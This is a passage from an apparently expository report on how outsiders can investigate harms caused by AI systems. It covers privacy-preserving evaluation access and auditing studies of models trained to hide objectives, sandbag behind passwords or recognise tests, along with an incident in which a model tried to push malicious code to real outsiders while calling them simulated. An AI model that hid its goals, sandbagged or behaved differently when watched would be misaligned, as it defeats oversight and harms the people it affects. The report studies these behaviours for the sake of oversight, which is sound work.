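Trials work best for common, mild outcomes. Fréget and colleagues planned for 8,000 people to finish their 28-day study, enough to detect a change of 0.06 standard deviations in loneliness. The injury in the earlier example has yearly rates of 6 in 10,000 among users and 4 in 10,000 among non-users. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need to follow about 196,000 people in each group for a full year. At those rates, we would expect fewer than one injury in either half of the French trial. An ethics board would also be unlikely to let researchers expose people to something they suspected of causing serious injury.

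A company could test whether a new feature causes harm by using a holdout. If a product has 100 million users and the company withholds the feature from 1 percent of them, the comparison group has a million people. But the company usually doesn't know which users end up in hospital, and linking its accounts to medical records would require consent or legal authority.

Epidemiologists often approach rare harms from the other end, by starting with people who have already come to harm. In a case-control study of chatbots and psychosis, for example, they might find 200 patients admitted with a first episode and 400 similar people from the same area without one. If 60 of the patients and 60 of the others had used chatbots heavily in the months before, the odds ratio would be

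(60/140) / (60/340) ≈ 2.4

For a rare harm, this is close to the relative risk. The study needs only 600 people, but it is again fully exposed to confounding, because someone in the early stages of psychosis may sleep badly and talk to a chatbot all night. Dated usage records would help show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first, and they would be more reliable than patients' memories. The company has these records, and patients can also donate them.

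A trial's average can also hide harm to some users if the chatbot helps others. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. Researchers can study such users separately if they recruit enough of them, but group results still do not establish whether a chatbot harmed a particular person. To assess that for any one of the 60 heavy users in the psychosis study, an evaluator would need the patient's conversations and some evidence of the patient's mental state before those conversations began.

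## The case for controlled access

The conversations of 60 psychiatric patients are among the most private records there are. If the company holding them gave copies to every researcher who asked, some would eventually leak and harm the patients a second time. Evaluators also ask for model weights and training data, which are sensitive too. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's filters and fine-tune away its refusals, and the training data may include trade secrets and personal information.

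Some researchers therefore want evaluators to have more than black-box access, but only as much as their question requires, and through arrangements that limit what they can take away. Toby Shevlane called this approach structured access in 2022, and in 2023 Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager investigated what access outside researchers would need to study leading models. An evaluator who wants to know whether a lender's model treats women worse may need only its decisions. To find out which component is responsible, the evaluator would have to swap activations, but could do this on the lender's servers without downloading the model.

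### Secrets on both sides

Most proposals have concentrated on protecting the company. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators have secrets to protect as well. They define the problem using lists of information. P_M is what the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to hide, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when

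P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The evaluator and the model's owner each need information that the other wants to keep secret. Suppose an evaluator needs activations from a bank's loan model, which the bank wants to keep secret. The bank wants to monitor what the evaluator runs, to make sure nobody copies the model. But monitoring would reveal which pairs of applications the evaluator is testing, and the bank could then correct only those cases.

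Volkswagen installed software in its cars that detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and let the emission controls underperform at all other times. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI developer would hardly need such software, because it usually knows when evaluators are testing and controls the system throughout.

Tests can also leak by accident. Questions that an evaluator sends through a company's API reach the company as plain text and could end up in the training data of its next model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. Such leaks inflate a model's scores. A company can promise not to store the questions, but the evaluator cannot easily check that it has kept the promise.

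Keeping a test method secret from the developer can also make the test less effective. After the group now called METR tested one of Anthropic's models, the company said it could have helped the group find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues accept this, but would rather give evaluators more information about the model than show the company the test.

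### Experiments on the company's servers

A research interface can provide de facto white-box access. To repeat the activation swap in the loan model, an evaluator would proceed as follows:

1. The evaluator writes a short program that describes the swap.
2. The evaluator sends the program to the company's server, which holds the weights.
3. The server runs the model with that change and returns the new scores.

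The weights never leave the server. The company has to build the interface and supervise its use. It can also read every program, so this arrangement does nothing to protect the evaluator's tests.

Software for examining the internals of large models exists, and Tlaie and Farrell name NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric as examples. But in January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model. In November, Trask and colleagues wrote that many evaluators do receive direct access to weights for some high-stakes tests. They gave no examples, and added that this access tends to go to people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees. Companies have been more willing to offer partial access. At various times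 they have let outsiders fine-tune models on their own data, adjust how a model picks its words, or see token probabilities.

### Reconstructing a model from its outputs

Outsiders can learn something about a model's weights even when the weights stay on a server. In its last step, a language model turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every word in its vocabulary. If the list had only two numbers and the vocabulary had 100,000 words, every set of scores would be a mixture of the same two patterns. Someone who collected a few sets could work out from this that the list had two numbers. The same reasoning applies to real lists, which have thousands of numbers. The patterns also contain information about the weights used in that last step.

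In the 2024 paper *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used token probabilities to recover part of a model. An evaluator who can also see activations and gradients might recover more, and Charnock and colleagues warn that this could include the model's weights.

A company can respond by returning less detail or limiting the number of queries, but both measures also hamper honest evaluators. Bucknall and colleagues think legal agreements could plausibly deal with the risk from token probabilities. They also suggest software that detects the systematic queries an extraction requires, but describe this as more hypothetical.

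### Writing the test on fake data

Evaluators who need logs or training data can analyse them without reading them. OpenMined, a nonprofit organization, develops software called PySyft for this purpose. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

1. The data's owner makes a mock version with the same format but invented contents.
2. The evaluator writes and debugs the analysis on the mock version.
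3. The owner reviews the code and approves it.
4. The computer runs the code on the real data and releases only the agreed result.

An evaluator investigating bromide poisoning could write a program that counts the conversations in which someone asked about replacing salt and the chatbot suggested bromide, and how many of those replies included a warning. The evaluator would receive only the two counts and would not read anyone's messages.

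Even a count can reveal what one person asked a chatbot. If the count is one, and the evaluator knows a man who poisoned himself with bromide, the evaluator can learn what he asked. Differential privacy, one of the protections that Tlaie and Farrell discuss, adds random noise to results to hide individuals. This works well for a rate across thousands of users, but it is useless for deciding whether a chatbot harmed one particular person, because the noise hides the fact in dispute. That person, or the family, would have to consent to a closer examination.

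People have used this approach on real systems. EleutherAI, a research group, worked with OpenMined to show that outsiders could run their own evaluation on a language model's non-public training data without seeing the data. An initiative that grew out of the 2019 Christchurch mosque attacks tested PySyft for studying online platforms' algorithms. According to *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, the initiative wanted to make such studies affordable for independent researchers while protecting users' privacy. The main burden is the time people spend preparing the mock data and reviewing code. The owner sees all of that code, so the evaluator's method is still exposed.

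### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave protects both the developer and the evaluator. It is a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory, so even the company operating it cannot read what it is processing. The manufacturer gives each chip secret keys, which the chip uses to sign a hash of the software it is running. Before sending any data, outsiders can check this signature to find out which program will handle the data.

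In Trask and colleagues' procedure, the model's owner and the evaluator first agree on a test, and one of them rents the enclave. Both then check the signed hash. The owner uploads the encrypted weights, and the evaluator uploads the encrypted test questions. They review each other's code, but each may black out parts of its own code that contain trade secrets if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the result and shuts down.

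OpenMined first tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. They used GPT-2, an old public model, instead of one of Anthropic's own, and five rows of a public biology dataset instead of secret questions. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including just over one minute of computing time. The evaluators could see the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

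In August 2026 Google announced a trial of double-blind evaluation on one of its commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that previously either the evaluator had to give the company its questions or the company had to give the evaluator the model's weights. In the trial, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model on unpublished questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the model's replies.

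Encryption slows the processor by less than 5 percent. But the protection in this case was weaker than an enclave is designed to provide. An enclave keeps data secret as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer do not collude. Here, Google owned both the cloud and the model, and its services also checked the chip's signature. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, and the team judged it too much work to replace, so AVERI had to accept software it could not fully inspect.

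The trial also gave the evaluators only the model's replies, so it was a black-box test with better secrecy. In principle, an enclave could run a patching experiment and release only the scores, but nobody involved reported trying this. Larger models would need many enclaves working together, which the team names as its next step.

Faulty software can undermine an enclave even when the chip works. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the firm's security review of a system that uses enclaves to process WhatsApp users' requests. The reviewers found 28 problems, eight of them severe. In one, the system loaded some settings after the chip had recorded which software it was running, so an insider at Meta could have added malicious code without changing the hash. A company that relies on an enclave still needs someone to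 look for such mistakes.

Investigators of past harms may find the signed hash more useful than the secrecy. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs language models in enclaves and publishes a publicly verifiable policy listing the approved versions of the model and the system prompt. If users' software saved that evidence with each reply, an investigator would have much of what is needed to link a system's behaviour to its version, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for.

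### Zero-knowledge proofs

A company can also run a test itself and prove that it did so honestly by using a zero-knowledge proof. This is a short file showing that a computation produced a certain result, without revealing the secret numbers used. Anyone can check the proof without having to trust the company or a chip manufacturer.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes how outsiders can audit a model's training without seeing the data or weights. The company publishes hashes of both, with a proof that training on that data produced those weights. An outsider then sends a program, such as one that checks the data for copies of a photographer's work. The company runs the program and publishes the answer with a proof that it ran the program correctly.

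They estimated the costs from cloud computing prices:

| Audit | What the company proves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Where an item ranks among a recommender's items, to within 1 percent | $10.59 |
| Copyright | Whether any of 1,020 training images resembles a given work | $108 |
| Counterfactual | How a recommender changes when its inputs or settings do | $8,456 |

The counterfactual audit applies a but-for test to the training process. The company trains the system twice, once with a given change and once without it, and proves that it carried out both runs correctly. An evaluator could use it to check whether a recommender would have promoted the same items without a suspect set of ratings.

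The system in that audit was small, with 6,040 users' ratings of 3,706 films. For an image classifier, proving a single training step on a single picture took between 47 seconds and five and a half minutes, although checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. The method also reveals the model's architecture, and it cannot detect data tampering that occurred before the company published the hash.

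*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a use that suits past harms better. A company publishes a model's test results with a hash of its weights. If a user later doubts an output, the user can challenge the company to prove that the model with that hash produced it. A company that had secretly switched to a cheaper model could not do so. The bromide patient's doctors could have used such a challenge to find out which version had answered him, if someone had saved the conversation and any random choices the model made.

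For chatbots this is still a long way off. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each needs its own proof, so a 300-token reply requires 300 proofs. South and colleagues demonstrated the method on small language models. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) reports proofs in under a second for models that work on tables of data, and reports that the approach also works for models with millions of parameters. The largest language models have about a million times as many, but a bank could probably use the approach for a simple credit-scoring model today.

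### Rooms and confidentiality duties

An older solution is to bring the evaluator to the material. The company screens visitors, escorts them to a room and lets them read documents or run tests on a monitored computer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) compares this to the "clean rooms" that companies use before a merger, where a separate team examines confidential information and takes no part in decisions that the information could improperly influence. Lawyers have inspected training data under similar conditions in copyright suits. An embedded evaluator goes further and works inside the company for an extended period.

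Working in a room at the company lets evaluators read real records and follow up on whatever surprises them. This protects the weights well, but the company can watch what the evaluators do. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluation to any remote arrangement but consider it impractical for now as a general system, partly because governments may suspect foreign evaluators of spying. On-site evaluation is also expensive. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a basic audit of a leading AI company would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one lasting several months might cost $1 million or more. These estimates cover the entire audit and are not specific to on-site work.

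No room can stop evaluators from remembering what they saw. If the same firm audits several AI companies, its staff may carry one company's methods to another without meaning to. Financial auditors face the same problem, and Tlaie and Farrell suggest borrowing their safeguards:

- training in how to handle confidential material, including simulated breaches
- contracts that set out the scope of the work and the penalties for disclosure
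- rules against conflicts of interest

Brundage and colleagues also propose professional sanctions for auditors who mishandle information. These duties cost little and work for a model of any size. AI companies already use such contracts when they give outsiders access to private information, though the public rarely sees the terms.

Confidentiality may hide an evaluator's findings as well as the company's secrets. For example, an evaluator might establish that a chatbot's system prompt contributed to a death but be unable to tell the family. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. To serve the family, the summary would have to state the cause and include enough of the evidence for another expert to challenge that finding. Tlaie and Farrell also warn that legal safeguards should not weaken protections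 for whistleblowers.

### Access levels for tests before release

Charnock and colleagues combine many of these options into three levels, which they match to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box access, including to versions from different points in training and versions without safety training; the model's written reasoning; the ability to switch filters off | System prompt and available tools; topics included in and excluded from the training data; the company's statements about its own tests; how well its filters perform | At least 20 business days |
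| 2 | Fine-tuning; control over how the model picks words; token probabilities; the filters' responses | Settings for tools and data connections; detailed descriptions of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| 3 | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards goals the evaluator defines; full access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data; design of the software around the model; full internal test reports; safety training data | More than 20 business days |

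Unlike Casper and colleagues, who reserve ordinary fine-tuning for de facto white-box access and above, they count it as grey-box access. They think companies could offer level 2 access today. External evaluators have often had less than even level 1 access. For example, those evaluating Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week.

The three levels are for finding dangerous capabilities before a company releases a model. They all leave out important evidence for investigating a past harm, including logs of real conversations, the documents that a system retrieved for a user, and the history of changes to the system prompt. The versions from different points in training may not include the one that the public was using on a given day. At level 3, an evaluator could examine every activation in the current version of ChatGPT without learning what the bromide patient had read. Charnock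 and colleagues say that evaluators benefit from continued access to a model after an update replaces it, but they don't include this in any level.

Some of the access that the levels provide would matter less for investigating a past harm. Evaluators examine versions without safety training to find the worst a model can do, but the bromide patient was using the ordinary product. Rerunning his conversation would require only black-box access to the version he used. An investigator may therefore need less access to the model than level 2 provides, but far more of the company's records than level 3 provides.

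### Questions nobody foresaw

Critics of controlled access can object that an interface supports only the queries its designers anticipated. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge this problem for training data. A tool that reports whether a dataset contains a particular item may be enough to settle a copyright claim, but not to discover what harmful material is in the dataset. Investigations often begin with something nobody was looking for. Before May 2025, no one would have thought to design a query that counted how often Grok brought up South Africa in unrelated conversations.

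Mock data makes this worse because it contains only what its author thought to invent. If some users typed "NaBr", the chemical formula for sodium bromide, a program searching for "bromide" would miss them, and the evaluator would have no reason to suspect it.

Defenders of controlled access can reply that the restriction comes from particular designs. De facto white-box access is defined as allowing any analysis of the model's internals. In OpenMined's 2024 trial, researchers could submit any code, including third-party software packages. But both organizations had to approve the code, which took most of the 28 minutes. At that pace, approvals for 100 follow-up questions would take about 45 hours. Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review, rather than computing power, are now the main obstacle to enclave tests.

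An evaluator could reduce the problem by combining arrangements. An evaluator who read a few hundred real conversations in a secure room would probably learn that people write "NaBr", and could then run a better program on millions of conversations without reading them. To speed up approvals, the company and the evaluator could appoint a neutral intermediary, which Bucknall and colleagues suggest as one way to protect both sides' secrets. The intermediary could check whether the evaluator's code tries to copy the model, without showing the company the test. The company would have to give up some control over the process, and both sides would have to agree on an intermediary they trusted.

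## Does opening the model change what evaluators find?

Secure rooms, enclaves and neutral intermediaries are justified only if evaluators who can see inside a model find things that others miss. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. Researchers have tested this kind of claim by planting a fault in a model and asking investigators to find it without telling them what it is. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can count how often investigators with each kind of access find it.

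### One hidden objective, four teams

These contests follow the design of a 2025 study by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The study involves reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give answers that score well. The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 flaws that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws, and finally to conceal its objective. The finished model also exploited flaws left out of the exploitation training, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, not just a set of specific behaviors.

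Four teams who knew none of this had up to three days to find out what was wrong. Three of them had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their methods included trick prompts, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that researchers can label. The fourth team could only query the model through an API and did not find the objective.

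This is weaker evidence for white-box access than it looks. If access had made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, the API team would still have had a one in four chance of being the one that failed.

The contest also gave teams the weights and training data together, so its results can't separate the effects of the two. The data alone might have been enough, because it included plain-English documents about the flaws the model was exploiting, which a team could find with a text search. A company's real training data will rarely contain a description of what is wrong with the model.

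Access to a model's internals can apparently be enough as well. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that turns activations into ordinary sentences. AI agents using it could work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

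Human teams are scarce and can't repeat an investigation once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) used an AI agent as the investigator instead, which let them run every investigation 16 times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The agent ended each investigation with ten guesses at the behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

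The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone. The researchers then added one tool at a time. Some of the black-box tools came with a helper model that wrote many varied prompts for the agent.

| Added to ordinary chat | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
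| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Reading summaries of a standard automated audit | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The helper made the difference. Without it, the same three techniques did no better than chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them.

The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on one group of models, those that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points after the stronger training against confessing.

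One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. On one version of that model, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle, a second model trained to answer questions about activations. Two of the black-box tools found it in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this behaviour. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another.

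White-box tools also produced false leads. A model steered towards honesty often reported faults it did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

These results suggest that internal access isn't always better, but they don't show that an ordinary account is enough. Users of a commercial chatbot usually can't choose the first words of its reply or switch off the chat format, so an evaluator would need the company's permission to use the most successful tools. The investigator was also a fairly weak model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might learn more from the activations.

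### Faults that questioning misses

Questioning a model can completely fail to reveal a fault that appears only in narrow circumstances. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), black-box auditors missed a planted loyalty unless they already knew whom the model favoured.

Sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do, is another hard case. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. One team prepared five models. Two performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

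In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and apply probes to the activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, while random guessing would average 2.5. They mistook all three harmless models for sandbaggers and missed one of the two real ones. They erred mainly by relying on transcripts and prompting, because the harmless models' odd habits looked suspicious. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger across many tests, but the odd habits also triggered them.

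In the second phase, the investigators had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single worked example of the right answer restored a sandbagger's full performance, which exposed the one they had missed. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it did not reliably show which models were sandbagging. The investigators finished with two of five correct.

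Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, studied models from which researchers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge. They tried to recover the knowledge with prompts and by directly changing the models' weights or activations. Fine-tuning quickly recovered knowledge that prompting missed. It also generally recovered more than the best prompts they tried, so evaluators can use what it recovers as a cautious estimate of what some future prompt might extract.

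Fine-tuning can recover knowledge that a user who can only send prompts may never get from the model, so finding that knowledge does not establish that the model helped the user plan an attack. To establish that, the evaluator would need the user's conversation with the model.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize a test and behave differently because of it. A language model may learn to do this without anyone intending it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that search for the grading program during a test, and puts the rate of awareness at 1 to 2 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 percent for experimental models. Apollo Research (2026) argues that external evaluators need white-box access because a model that behaves well only during tests would pass a black-box test.

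Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its safety report on that model, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed internal activation patterns associated with recognizing a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests. Hobbhahn reports that removing awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it reduced such behaviour.

At least some of the good behaviour in those tests therefore seems to have depended on the model recognizing that it was being tested. An outside tester can make a test more realistic but can't switch off that recognition. Still, steering may change more than researchers intend, and here they have no planted answer to check against. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the system cards for Sonnet 4.5 and the later Claude Mythos 5 mostly hedge such findings.

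The problem also affects investigations of real incidents. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it tried to get malicious code into software belonging to people outside the exercise. Its written reasoning often described these people as part of a simulation, so an obvious possible cause was that it mistakenly believed they weren't real.

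Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the situation in a simulated copy. They found that the model gave invalid reasons for calling its targets simulated, and frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI's blog post adds that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. This but-for test of the excuse needed no access to the weights, but it assumes that the model took the statement as true, which activations might help to check.

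Newer Claude models behaved better in the replays. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Suppressing that awareness, as in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, would test this more directly than an outsider can with prompts.

Evaluation awareness matters less for a case like the bromide poisoning, because an evaluator replaying that conversation would send the model the same words a real user typed, with nothing added to suggest a test. Replaying an agent's actions is harder because someone has to simulate the websites and people it dealt with.

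### Behaviours nobody planted

The contests with planted faults mostly measure how well investigators can find what is wrong with a model. After an injury, the harmful output is often already known, and evaluators have to explain why the model produced it. An evaluator who is bad at finding hidden loyalties could still be good at explaining why a model gave a bad answer about salt.

Karvonen and colleagues came closer to that second task by studying faults that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI investigator pick out unexpected behaviour. The investigator then varied the prompt and measured how often the behaviour recurred.

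In one case, the model Gemma 3 described a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for the numbers it could produce in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had misled the model. In another case, a model invented a file name because its system prompt required a reply with no other text. Without that instruction, it pointed out that the file was missing.

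The researchers then tested whether three tools that read activations would help another AI predict the results of such edits. All three had helped in contests with planted faults, but here none of them improved predictions over those made from the transcript alone. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they changed the score for Gemma by between −0.012 and +0.004. Results were similar when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions instead of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5 also searched overnight for better ways to use the tools, but this brought no improvement.

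Planted faults may be easier to see in the activations. If a model was trained to keep a secret word, its activations may contain traces of that word even when nothing in the conversation mentions it. But in the Gemma case, the cause was in the prompt. The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The output of the tool that turns activations into sentences included a causal link for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

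Karvonen and colleagues also looked at four published cases in which that tool had suggested a cause. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible explanations. The published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time. In one case, a model answered an English question in Russian because someone had translated the questions in its fine-tuning data but left the answers in the original language. Confirming that cause requires access to the fine-tuning data, even though it is easy enough to guess.

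Internal access may still be useful for finding causes. The study excluded activation patching and steering because they come too close to running the experiment whose result the AI had to predict. It also left out rare behaviours and those without a clear cause in the prompt, where evaluators would most need internals. But it does show how much evaluators can learn from replay. A complete investigation cost about $2, excluding the cost of running the model under study, and required only the full prompt and the ability to edit it and rerun the model. For a commercial chatbot, the full prompt includes the company's system prompt, which outsiders usually can't see.

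### Limits of looking inside

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, someone training some simple kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, even with access to the weights and training data.

Ordinary faults are difficult to find because the tools are unreliable. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims in the output of the tool that turns activations into sentences, but found that training it for longer could make it worse at some auditing tasks. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, but in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

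Black-box methods may also be getting weaker. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for an investigator to read. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Questioning worked well in AuditBench, but the models tested were older open ones, and the results may not carry over to the systems involved in future harms.

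### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive study would need real faults whose causes someone had established independently. Developers could supply these from their own past mistakes. After an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users, a company could retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, to find the cause, and not tell the evaluators what it found.

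Every evaluator would get the harmful conversation, the system prompt and the ability to rerun the model. The organizers would then randomly give a quarter of the evaluators access to the model's internals, a quarter access to its training data, a quarter both and a quarter neither. This would separate the effect of internals from the effect of training data, which the contest with four teams did not do. Evaluators with access to internals would have to be able to change activations as well as read them. Each evaluator would name only one cause and predict what would happen if the developer removed it. The organizers should include some cases in which the model was not at fault, so that they can count false accusations.

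Suppose access to internals raised the success rate from 50 to 70 percent. The study would need about 93 investigations with internals and 93 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. It would also need dozens of different faults, because repeated runs on the same fault provide less information. AI agents could do most of the investigating, as they did in AuditBench. The retraining would probably cost far more than the investigations, and only the developer could retrain a closed model.

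## Can a harm be traced to training data?

Retraining a model with something left out can also show whether particular training data caused a harm. Suppose the investigators of the bromide poisoning suspect the passages in ChatGPT's training data that treat bromide as a substitute for chloride. Call all the training data D and the suspect passages S. Let f measure the behaviour in question, here how often the model suggests bromide when someone reruns the patient's conversation. Then

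effect of S = f(model trained on D) − f(model trained on D without S)

If the original model suggests bromide in 30 percent of reruns and the retrained model does so in 5 percent, the passages account for 25 percentage points. If the retrained model still suggests it in 29 percent, the passages made little difference, perhaps because a model can work out the swap from general chemistry.

Few people can run this test because it requires the full training data, the training code and a new training run for every set of suspect passages. Training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the data, so two models trained on the same data differ somewhat. The investigator has to average over several runs or repeat the original order exactly.

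Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, reran part of the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small language model whose data and code the Allen Institute for AI has published. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens in the original order, replaced 0.135 percent of them with their own documents, and compared the result with the institute's model. This was only about 1 percent of the model's training, which had begun with 4 trillion tokens. With a closed model, only the developer could run even this partial test.

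### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions estimate what retraining would show. The reasoning for a single training example, z, has three steps:

1. Training looks for the weights that make the model's average error as small as possible. At that point, the gradients of the error on all n examples add up to zero.
2. Without z, they no longer do, so the weights would have to shift until the remaining gradients balance again. The size of the shift depends on H, a table of how the gradients change as the weights change. The shift is roughly (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the error on z.
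3. Multiplying the shift by ∇f, the gradient of the behaviour, gives the change in the behaviour.

The effect is the original model's behaviour minus the retrained model's, so the sign flips:

effect of z ≈ −(1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

The investigator adds up the estimates for a set of examples. The calculation assumes that the shift is small and that training reached the lowest point, but developers of large models usually stop before then. For a model with 70 billion weights, H would have about 5 billion trillion entries, so practical methods have to approximate it.

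*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes a common way to check the estimates. Researchers retrain a model on many random subsets of its data and see whether the estimates rank the retrained models' outputs correctly. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 versions of GPT-2, each trained on half the data. Nobody could afford to retrain a leading commercial model that many times, so the evidence comes from small models.

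The evidence that a harm can be traced to training data is mixed. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports that existing methods' estimates of how training data affects large models often correlate only weakly with the results of retraining. Its own method nearly matched retraining by calculating how each example affects the final model through every step of training. An external evaluator would need the complete training setup to use this method.

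Finding a few important examples is easier than predicting the size of their effect. *DATE-LM* (2025) tested the easier task on models that had learned planted errors, such as "Canada" in place of "Italy". The researchers removed the ten top-ranked examples for each error and retrained the models. The errors became less common, and they fell more when attribution methods ranked the examples than when simpler baselines did.

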